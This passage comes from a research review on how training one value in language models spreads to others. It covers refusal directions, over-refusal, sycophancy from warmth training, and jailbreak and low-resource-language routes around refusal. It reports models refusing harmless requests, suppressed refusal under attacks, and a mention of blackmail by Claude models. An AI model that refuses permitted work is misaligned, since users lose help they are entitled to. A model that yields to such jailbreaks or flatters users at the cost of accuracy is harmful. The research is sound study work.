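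The networks differ greatly inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate units correspond to parts such as the mouth and eyes. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing almost any weight distorts the picture incoherently. Looking at combinations of units instead of single ones revealed no hidden order.

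This result is a strong counterexample to the idea that correct behaviour guarantees shared features, but it is weaker evidence about broad training, because the trained network learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with two skulls, or eight, or trillions, but leave that experiment to future work. The network might unify its pieces, or it might add more pieces and make fewer errors.

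Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They point out that GPT-4 could have one general procedure for addition, or more separate procedures that cover more cases. The outputs alone are not enough to tell which. GPT-3's failure also does not prove that it had two procedures for addition, since it could have misread the question about animals.

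Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough total while another works out the last digit. This differs from the method taught in schools, and some researchers count it as a sign of fracture, but the two paths do different parts of one job. Fracture would require different paths for the same job, such as one for sums about money and another for sums about animals.

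The sharpest disagreement with the multitask hypothesis is over whether learning many things at once can cause fracture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it could, because a language model meets calculus in its training data before it has mastered arithmetic, and so may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus alone. Park's crossing task is evidence against a general rule that broad training causes fracture, since the network learned the task only when another was present from the start. But in the distance task, new knowledge stayed within the context where the network learned it, which is the sort of damage Kumar and colleagues predict. Park's networks learned in this partly fractured way even though they had a unified map by most measures.

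Early training can also leave lasting differences. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same 10,000 further updates. Their average accuracy ended at 98.6% and 98.5%, but their representations still differed measurably, and they disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions. In Park's one-task networks, the map took its final shape in about the first 15% of training and barely changed while accuracy continued to improve. If large models behave the same way, broad training that starts late may reorganize features less than broad training from the beginning.

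### Features shared across languages

Languages offer a good test of feature sharing in real models because the same question can be asked in several languages without changing its meaning. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active and led to a feature for largeness, which later processing turned into a word in the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

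Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models so that they could control the mixture of languages. They used English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. They then trained a transcoder, a second network that breaks a model's processing into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature they calculated the share *p* of its activity that fell in each language, and from these shares a score:

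−Σ *p* log *p* / log 5.

The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language, 0.43 for one equally active in two, and 1 for one equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. This pattern held for every mixture. It also appeared in a model trained on equal parts of the four languages other than English, so the shared features were not simply English features that the model reused for other languages.

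Harrasse and colleagues did not find the pattern in models with only four layers. They take this as a sign that sharing needs a minimum model size, but those models were also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text. Processing of words such as "the" stayed mostly specific to each language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) places the most widely shared features of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, in the early to middle layers, and those shared by only two to eight languages in the middle to late layers. Across the studies, the last layers are more specific to particular languages, but the findings differ on how early sharing begins.

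The models shared features across languages but still performed better in some languages than in others. Harrasse and colleagues examined questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. They traced these failures partly to weak activity in the later, language-specific features and partly to how the models split words into tokens. Arabic words were often split into small fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble. A model's values could fail to generalize in a similar way if the model represented the relevant concept in a new setting but that concept influenced its response too weakly.

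The results on languages show that broadly trained language models share features, but they provide little evidence of how much of the sharing comes from breadth. Harrasse and colleagues included at least four languages in every mixture, and Anthropic compared models of different sizes. Neither study compared broad with narrow training using the same total amount of computation. Park's experiment comes close, since all its networks had the same size and processed the same number of examples, but it used tiny models and an artificial world. A comparable test for language models would train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on many tasks and one on few, and then alter individual features to see how many tasks each feature affects.

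## How training one value changes others

If a model uses the same features in two situations, training it on one should change what it does in the other. A very simple network is enough to work out the size and direction of this change.

### One training step

Suppose a network gives every request *x* a refusal score, *s*(*x*) = *w*·*h*(*x*), and a higher score makes refusal more likely. Here *h*(*x*) lists the features that the network detects in the request, and *w* lists how much each feature counts towards refusing. To teach the network to refuse request *a*, training moves *w* in the direction that raises *s*(*a*) fastest, which is the direction of *h*(*a*) itself. With a step of size *η*, the new weights are *w* + *ηh*(*a*). The score of any other request *b* then changes by

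(*w* + *ηh*(*a*))·*h*(*b*) − *w*·*h*(*b*) = *η* *h*(*a*)·*h*(*b*).

Training on *a* changes the score of *b* in proportion to the overlap between their features. If the overlap is zero, the score of *b* stays the same, and if it is negative, the score falls. The formula has no term for whether the model should refuse *b*, so overlap transfers good and bad changes equally.

### Why variety needs contrast

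This example describes each request by three features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent: the request is harmful, it contains a word for a weapon, and it comes in an ordinary chat. A chat message asking for help with building a bomb is (1, 1, 1). Two other requests can test what the model learns from the bomb request. The model should refuse a request to use software tools to wipe a hospital's records, which is (1, 0, 0) because it is harmful but has neither of the other features. It should answer a chat question about who invented the cannon, which is (0, 1, 1). All weights start at zero, and every training step has size 1.

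| Training examples | Weights | Score of harmful tool request | Score of harmless chat question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Also refuse (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Also answer (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

After one example, the model gives the history question a higher refusal score than the attack on the hospital, because the question shares two features with the bomb request and the attack shares only one. A second harmful example, from tool use, makes the two scores equal. Ten such examples would raise the attack's score to 11 and leave the history question's at 2. The ranking is then correct, but to refuse only the attack, the model also needs a threshold between 2 and 11, and examples of refusal alone don't teach it to put the threshold there.

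By contrast, training the model to answer the harmless question removes the weight on weapon words and on chat, so only harm still counts. Many other harmless examples would work less well. An everyday chat message with no weapon word, (0, 0, 1), would leave weights of (2, 1, 0), and the cannon question would still score 1. To isolate the intended feature, a developer needs varied cases that call for refusal and harmless cases that share their superficial features. Over-refusal in real models seems to result from a lack of such harmless cases.

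Real training takes smaller steps on examples the model already handles well, so the weights would not be whole numbers. But the overlaps would still determine which way each example pushes the others.

### The general form and its limits

Training a real network changes the weights in every layer, including those that produce the features. Let *f*(*x*) be the output of interest and ∇*f*(*x*) its gradient with respect to all the weights. A small step that raises *f*(*a*) changes *f*(*b*) by approximately

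*η* ∇*f*(*a*)·∇*f*(*b*).

The dot product is called the neural tangent kernel. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives it and extends it to a whole training set. The change in *b* is then a sum over all training examples, each weighted by its current error and its overlap with *b*. In the refusal example, only *w* could change, and the gradient with respect to *w* is *h*(*x*), so the formula reduces to the simpler one.

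If training also changes the features, transfer depends on other overlaps too. Suppose the features are a linear function of the raw inputs, *h*(*x*) = *Vx*, and training adjusts both *V* and *w*. The overlap becomes *h*(*a*)·*h*(*b*) + (*w*·*w*)(*a*·*b*), where the second term depends on how similar the raw inputs are. Comparing activations in a single layer therefore shows only part of what determines transfer.

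The gradient formula holds only for small steps. Suppose an output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. If one step lowers each weight by 0.6, the formula predicts an output of −0.2, but the true output is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026) works through a similar case, where the formula predicts that a model will lose a capability but the actual step preserves it.

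It also assumes that gradients stay the same from one step to the next, which means the network's features are fixed. According to the lectures, this is a problem because a network with a frozen kernel cannot learn new features, which is much of what deep learning does. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) measured how much the kernel changes during training. It changed rapidly at the start, and within three or four passes through the data it performed three times as well as the kernel of the untrained network. Later it changed at a steady rate.

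Post-training starts long after that early period, so the approximation should be better there. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) uses the approximation to study how a single training example affects a model's other outputs. Some evidence also suggests that gradients predict how character traits interact. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) examines a defence that applies a trait's internal direction while a model trains on bad data. Measured beforehand, the cosine similarity between that direction and the training gradients predicted how well a malice direction would protect against data that taught sycophancy, and vice versa.

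### A table of transfer between values

Liu and colleagues made the largest direct measurement of transfer between values. They reduced 211 rules in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models to 66 values that can be tested in a single exchange, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and leaving out warnings about very unlikely harms. For each of 49 values, they collected 4,000 preference pairs from public datasets and trained a separate model with DPO. They also used supervised fine-tuning, with 5,000 synthetic conversations per value.

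The researchers ran these experiments on four base models, which were versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 8 and 30 billion. Before DPO, they trained each base model to follow instructions, using data from which they had removed examples touching on any of the 66 values. The results form eight tables, one for each combination of base model and training method. Each table has 49 rows for the values trained and 66 columns for the values tested. Each of its 3,234 cells holds a transfer score, which is positive if training on the row's value strengthened the column's value and negative if training weakened it.

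Training on a value had an average transfer score of 0.26 to 0.42 on that same value, depending on the model and method. Side effects on other values were somewhat smaller. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value, and the average absolute effect on other values was 0.18. The worst side effect was −0.79, meaning that training on one value removed about four fifths of the model's adherence to another.

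Some negative cells result from the test's design. Each of its 11,188 scenarios sets two of the values against each other, so a model that acts on one acts against the other. A gain for one value is therefore usually a loss for another. The tables are a good measure of how training rearranges a model's priorities, but they could hardly show a general improvement in all 66 values even if one had happened.

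The side effects were consistent between models. Two tables of side effects made with the same training method on different models had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, even when the models came from different developers and differed fourfold in size. Correlations between DPO and supervised fine-tuning tables were only 0.58 to 0.69, even when both tables came from the same model. The choice of training data and method therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model. The consistency may simply be due to all four models learning from the same examples. If the preference pairs for honest feedback also happen to favour bluntness, every model trained on them will become blunter, regardless of its internal features.

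### How well similarity predicts transfer

If overlapping features cause transfer, researchers should be able to predict it before training. Liu and colleagues had a model write responses for and against each value, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations in a single layer. This difference is a direction that represents the value, often called a persona vector. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of directions and checked whether the most similar pairs also had the highest transfer scores.

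The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. A developer who judges from a list of principles which ones belong together may therefore learn almost nothing about how they will interact in training. Comparing the text of example responses worked much better than comparing descriptions but worse than comparing activations, so part of the gain came from using examples of behaviour instead of descriptions. *May research note* (Liu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.32 in an earlier pilot with nine prohibitions.

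The similarities between values were also consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between the similarity tables from different setups. Grouping a larger list of 266 values by these similarities gave four clusters: care for the user's relationships and emotional growth, rigour in reasoning and work, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, and most of the rest is not noise. The highest correlation any symmetric measure could have reached was 0.89, and the transfer table of a different model trained by the same method would have been a far better predictor than any internal similarity. So the similarity of values' representations misses a lot of regular structure in how the values affect each other. Since the models' similarity tables agree so closely,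 they presumably all miss much the same structure.

Part of the explanation may lie in the training data. The researchers computed each value's direction from general examples of that value, which don't reflect whatever else a particular dataset teaches. Using the actual DPO pairs instead improved the persona vectors only slightly, within the margin of error, and made a gradient-based method clearly worse. Under the overlap formula, the actual pairs should have helped, because training follows their gradients. But the method took gradients at the activations of one layer, which is a crude substitute for the gradient over all the weights, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the general examples show a sharper contrast between following a value and violating it.

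The 0.45 correlation may also overstate how much detail the similarities capture. In *Where do LLM values come from?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) tried to predict from post-training data which of 265 values a model would express more after training. Most of their predictions beat chance, but they call the results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations were too simple. Values that often lead to refusal tended to rise and fall together, and how closely each value was tied to refusal could often account for the changes about as well as their predictions did. The directions for different values also shared a large component, and predictions from that component alone were sometimes slightly better than predictions from the full directions. The 66 values of Liu and colleagues include several that favour caution and several that oppose needless warnings and refusals, so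 a single direction running from cautious to compliant could also be producing some of their correlation.

Training on one of the datasets that Sun and colleagues studied made the model less safe, when the method had predicted the opposite. The dataset's preference pairs came from a collection meant to teach harmlessness, and the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a change towards safety. But even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written on its own. The method missed this because it compared only the two responses in each pair, and the effect of an example depends on how the model already behaves.

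### Coherence and breadth

Developers train a model on many values together. Liu and colleagues studied this by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 64 sets of six values. They defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity over its 15 pairs of values, and chose sets that ranged widely in coherence. They then tested each model under pressure by inserting a reply that violated one of its values.

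Models trained on more coherent sets of values returned to those values more often. The rank correlation was 0.43 after controlling for how well each model followed its values without pressure, and two other ways of scoring robustness gave 0.58 and 0.62. Coherence calculated from written descriptions was not significantly related to robustness.

The overlap formula suggests why coherence might help. If each value has a feature vector of length 1, and the model takes one training step on each of *n* values whose average cosine similarity is *c*, the average rise in score per value is 1 + (*n* − 1)*c*. Having more values increases this average when *c* is positive and reduces it when *c* is negative, because training on one value then partly undoes training on the others. For six values, the average rise is 2 if *c* is 0.2, but only 0.5 if *c* is −0.1.

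If a developer divides a fixed amount of training among *n* values, each value rises by (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*, where *c* is the fraction of the gain from training one value that carries over to each of the others. With *c* at 0.2, the rise is 1 for a single value, 0.33 for six and 0.21 for sixty. In a very broad set, almost all of each value's rise comes from training on the others, so it depends almost entirely on *c*. If the added values are less related to the rest, *c* falls as *n* rises. Adding a value to a constitution may therefore weaken the ones already in it.

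Every set in the experiment had six values and 12,000 examples, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about breadth, such as whether sixty values would hold up worse than six. Coherence may not be the cause of the robustness. The most coherent of many random sets probably share some values, and a few of the 49 values are about standing firm, such as pointing out obvious flaws when everyone else agrees. A set of such values would be both coherent and robust.

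An experiment on a different kind of trait gives better evidence that mixing matters. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each model's reactions all came from a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable or unlovable. The models then became more likely to choose answers reflecting that belief when asked about other things, including how they would cope with a problem or explain a success. The share of such answers rose by an average of 14 to 24 percentage points, from about 17%. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not produce this shift, and replacing some of the reactions with ones from a second belief weakened it.

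Wu and colleagues also found a direction in activation space that caused part of the effect. Adding it to the activations of a model that had received none of this training shifted the model's answers towards the belief, though less than training did. This is stronger evidence for a shared feature than a correlation between similarities. A general swing towards positive or negative answers explained a good deal of the pattern (*R*² = 0.30), and including the specific belief raised *R*² to 0.40.

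More coherence isn't always better, however. In the refusal example, the harmless question removed the weight on weapon words by counteracting the harmful requests. A constitution that asks a model both to be cautious in unclear situations and to help with low-risk requests contains the same kind of conflict. Dropping the second value would make the set more coherent, but the model might then be very reliably cautious, even where caution is wrong. The pressure test would give that model a high score because it measures whether a model keeps to its trained values, not whether it recognizes cases where they shouldn't apply.

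### Side effects of good values

Training can also change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions that reflected a belief in being incapable. The models then answered "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously got right. They did this three to six times as often as models trained on reactions that reflected the opposite belief, although none of the training data concerned factual questions.

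Ordinary safety training can also cause spillover. Developers often train models not to claim consciousness. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that this training also makes models attribute less mind to non-human entities than people typically do. Later training can weaken a value, too. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model that had learned compassion for animals scored 60.2% on a test of it. The score fell to 35.7% after fine-tuning on general helpfulness data but did not change significantly after fine-tuning on code (65.2%). This fits the overlap account, since questions about animals have more in common with general conversation than with programming, but the comparison used only 30 test questions and one dataset of each kind.

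In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to instil 15 different values in eight open models. They sorted existing preference data by the values that the responses expressed, trained on each subset with DPO, and added an instruction to express the value. Training on one value also strengthened related ones. Models trained on creativity talked more about innovation, and those trained on justice talked more about fairness. Training on honesty, empathy or respect for the law increased refusals of harmful requests, although the data for these values did not come only from safety datasets. Training on creativity reduced refusals more than training on deception or violence did. The 500 test requests were all harmful, so the increases could reflect better judgement or just a greater tendency to refuse.

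All 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and validating. Arora and colleagues describe this as more sycophantic, but they measured how much the models affirmed the user's feelings and experience, which is different from agreeing with false statements. It is hard to tell how much of the effect came from training. In the fully post-trained version of OLMo 2, the intended value appeared in 2.7% of responses at first, 3.9% after training alone, 53.8% with the instruction alone, and 56.4% with both. The side effects were measured with both, so in models like this one the instruction probably caused most of them.

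Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, provide better evidence that training is responsible. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. Then they fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and tested them on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

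The warmer models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, or about 60%. The increase was 11 points when the user's message contained a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The models had seen few if any false answers in training, so they didn't learn the errors by copying them.

Several checks point to warmth as the cause. Three of the models did about as well as before, or better, after the same training with the responses rewritten in a cold, direct style. Warm responses were shorter, but the difference in length accounted for less than half a point of the increase. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. They also did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those standard tests would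 have missed the problem.

The reason warmth reduces accuracy is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind, so warm language and agreement go together in the text that models learn from. They also suggest that human raters may reward warmth over correctness. Either way, a model could represent warmth and agreement in overlapping ways, so training that strengthens one would strengthen the other. Nobody has yet shown this by finding the two features in these models and changing them separately.

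If that explanation is right, the remedy should be to add training examples that show kindness or agreement without the other. The warm training data contained few of these, just as the bomb request on its own gave the toy model no way to distinguish harm from weapon words. Ibrahim and colleagues propose adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, though they have not tested whether a model trained this way would stay both warm and accurate.

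## Refusal: how far it transfers and where it overshoots

Researchers understand the internal workings of refusal better than those of any other trained-in value. It is also easy to test for both kinds of failure, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded each model's activations between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. Then they subtracted the harmless group's average from the harmful group's, much as Liu and colleagues later did for other values. For example, if the harmful average were (4, 2) and the harmless average were (1, 2), the difference would be (3, 0), a direction along the first activation only.

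Features equally common in both groups, such as length or politeness, cancel out in the subtraction, but any other difference between the groups remains. If the harmful instructions were also ruder, the direction would partly encode rudeness. Arditi and colleagues calculated one candidate direction for each layer and position, and kept the one that strongly affected refusal and had little effect on other behaviour.

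They tested 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Suppressing activity along the direction stopped the models from refusing many harmful instructions, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

The harmful instructions covered many topics, so these models had not simply learned a separate refusal for each one. The direction meets the test for a shared feature because changing it changes the model's behaviour across tasks. But all 13 models had received broad safety training, and the study did not compare them with narrowly trained ones. It therefore supports the link from shared features to behaviour, but provides little evidence about whether broad training produced the shared feature.

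A common refusal direction also does not guarantee that a model recognizes harm everywhere. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some attacks, a model still represented a request as harmful but did not refuse it. A model with a common refusal direction could also fail to recognize that a request is harmful, and so never trigger refusal.

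### One direction or several

Later studies found that more than one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging, and found multidimensional cones in which every direction controls refusal. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because later layers combine them, so the researchers also looked for directions that stay unaffected when another one changes, and found several.

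Their method also had fewer side effects. Suppressing the averaged direction in Gemma 2 9B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Suppressing the direction found by gradient descent lowered it only to 56.7. Some of the apparent connection between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from the averaging method.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, questions with missing information, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model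 refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more details.

The directions differed more when suppressed. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still refused about 30–50% of the prompts in the other categories. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar separation in Gemma 2 9B between refusing harmful requests and refusing questions about the model itself. The two directions are 75° apart, and suppressing one mainly affects its own kind of refusal.

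Several routes therefore seem to lead to refusal, and pushing the model far enough along any of them makes it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Safety training that simply made the model refuse more often would look like successful transfer on any test made up only of harmful requests.

### Languages, rewording and formats

By 2024, several groups had reported that harmful requests that models refused in English could succeed in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for the cause by translating harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. A direction calculated from English prompts controlled refusal in the other languages too, and so did directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai.

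The models nevertheless refused much less in some languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. Their measurements only partly support this, because the same model had a higher separation score for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22) but complied with only 3.5% of the harmful German prompts.

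*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. The model refused about 95% of harmful prompts in English, 75% in Belarusian, 12% in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction raised the rate to 99% in Belarusian, 59% in Bashkir and 57% in Tajik. The model could therefore still refuse to some extent in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful requests in those languages rarely triggered a refusal.

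Directions calculated from the Bashkir and Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language, presumably because the model refused too few of those prompts for the averages to capture refusal. Ivanova counted every response that was not a refusal as compliance, so some of those responses may have been confused rather than compliant. Both language studies tested open models from 2024, and refusal rates may be quite different in current models.

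Rewording a request can have a similar effect. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that one kind of attack, which adds text to the end of a harmful request, weakens activity along the refusal direction. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary refusals with explanations. The model then complied with 2% of the harmful requests in two sets of direct questions, but with an average of 21% on four benchmarks that use jailbreak-style prompts, which are designed to get around refusals. These benchmarks also contain different requests from the direct sets, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

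*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that the refusal direction is less active when Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B answer multiple-choice questions than when they answer open ones. Changing activity along the direction had the expected effect in both formats, so the weakness here too seems to be in what activates refusal.

Using software tools is a bigger change of format than answering with a letter. Kutasov and colleagues blamed blackmail by Claude 4 models on the lack of tool use in safety training. The same lack could plausibly make models less reliable at refusing harmful requests when they use tools, although blackmail is a different fault from accepting a harmful request.

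### Training on one harmful topic

The failures so far all involve a change in how someone makes a request, but refusal can spread very far across topics. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion. They wanted it to keep answering factual questions about the same political subjects.

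The researchers had the model write its own training examples by giving it about 40,000 harmful political prompts with an instruction to refuse. A separate classifier checked the responses. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (about 20%) produced no acceptable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that number to 79. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting refusals without adding any harmless examples.

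They measured over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are not, such as how to blow up a balloon. They also measured unsafe responses on three general benchmarks, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political prompts refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe responses, average of three general benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
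| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

The model also went from refusing 5 of the 250 safe prompts to refusing 185, so the first two rows alone aren't enough to show that it learned a general value from a single topic.

By a rough calculation, little of the change came from better judgement. Suppose the model gives every prompt a refusal score and refuses if the score is above a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and safe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. The gap between their averages then measures how well the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart. Before training, about 74% of harmful prompts got a safe response, which puts their average 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold. Only 2% of safe prompts got a refusal, which puts their average 2.1 below it, so the gap is 2.7. After training, the average is 3.0 above the threshold for harmful prompts and 0.6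 above it for safe ones, and the gap is 2.3.

This calculation treats every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal and combines benchmarks that use different judges, so the exact values are unreliable. But they don't suggest that the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The results look like a general increase in refusal, similar to what Joad and colleagues produced by strengthening a direction, though nobody measured that direction in this model.

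### Harmless near-misses

López-Ávila and colleagues also built pairs of prompts on the same subject that ask for different things. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the prompt to refuse asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious. Many people would consider the second request ordinary political argument. The researchers acknowledge that where to draw this line is up to whoever deploys the model.

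A separate run tested the effect of this boundary data, using refusals from the single-attempt method. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to training cut false refusals from 32.94% to 4.16% on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Correct refusals also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model answered about 443 more harmless prompts and refused 64 fewer harmful ones. In the bell-curve calculation, the gap between the two kinds of prompt grew from 1.8 to 2.9 standard deviations, so the boundary data made the model better at telling them apart as well as less inclined to refuse.

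The improvement did not extend to unrelated topics, even though training on politics had spread refusal to them. In another comparison, similar training pairs cut false refusals near the political boundary from 53% to 4.6%, but the model refused 13.2% of the safe XSTest prompts both with and without the pairs. A second model also improved near the boundary but not on XSTest. Perhaps the pairs mainly taught the model to distinguish factual questions from requests for persuasion, which doesn't help it recognize safe prompts on other topics.

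A more varied set of harmless examples reduced false refusals on XSTest. The set contained nearly 12,000 prompts of 18 types, including figurative language and words with both a dangerous and an innocent meaning. However, ten of those types closely match the ten kinds of safe prompt in XSTest, so the result may overstate how well the model would handle unfamiliar harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Replacing answers from an outside dataset with the model's own checked answers to the same prompts also cut XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe responses rose slightly.

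### How harmless phrases come to trigger refusal

A harmful training example usually contains a lot of harmless language. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse this request may also start to refuse others that contain phrases such as "create a video" and "can you help me".

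To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests so that only their harmless content remained. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these rewrites. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, along with 96% of looser GPT-4o rewrites that kept only the general idea. When training also included ordinary harmless examples, it refused 71% of the close rewrites and 45% of the looser ones. In a Llama 2 model, activations were closer to those of the triggers for harmless requests it refused than for those it answered.

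The researchers then compared two sets of harmless training data, one with about 22,000 general instructions and the other with 248 examples made from the harmless content of the harmful requests.

| Llama 3 without earlier safety training | No refusal training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused (GSM-8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
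| Harmless prompts that seem harmful refused (OrBench-H) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused (Sorry-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The small set worked far better, much as the harmless near-miss did in the three-feature worked example. The model still refused more harmless requests than before on every benchmark in the table, and it complied with slightly more of the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount some responses, but this is unlikely to explain a fall from 96% to 1% on mathematics problems.

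### Reasons instead of stock phrases

Changing the responses can help even when no prompts are added. Kim and Kim divided refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation that follows it. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the responses to the harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

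| Response to harmful requests in training | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Direct harmful requests answered (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 4% |

The polite opening did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, although it contains no refusal. The damage seems to come largely from starting the response to every harmful request the same way. A model can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever a few suspicious words appear, but an explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal depends on what the user asked for.

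In another experiment, Kim and Kim chose one of five words and added the stock refusal only to responses to requests containing that word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% after training on reasons alone. When it was any of the other four words, the model still answered close to 88% of these questions. The effect was less specific for "money". The model answered 60% of harmless questions containing "money" after training on reasons alone, 36% when "money" was the chosen word, and 42% when it was any of the others. Removing the stock refusal raised compliance with one set of direct harmful requests from 2% to 6%. On the jailbreak-style benchmarks, the model did about as well with reasons alone as with reasons and the stock refusal.

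### Losing refusal in later training

Refusal often weakens when developers fine-tune a safe model on harmless data for some other purpose. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) suggests that uniform refusals are especially vulnerable because they differ so much from the rest of the model's language. Half of Llama 3 8B's responses to harmful instructions began with the same five-word phrase, while the most common opening in its responses to ordinary instructions appeared only about 1% of the time.

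Zhang and colleagues trained a model to give one fixed refusal to every harmful prompt. It learned this within about 100 steps, as quickly as it learned to give an irrelevant fixed sentence. On a matched set of prompts, the two fixed sentences produced gradients of about the same size, more than seven times as large as those for responses tailored to each prompt. Training apparently had to change the model in a large, specific way to make it produce a sentence it would not otherwise have written, and later training could easily reverse that change.

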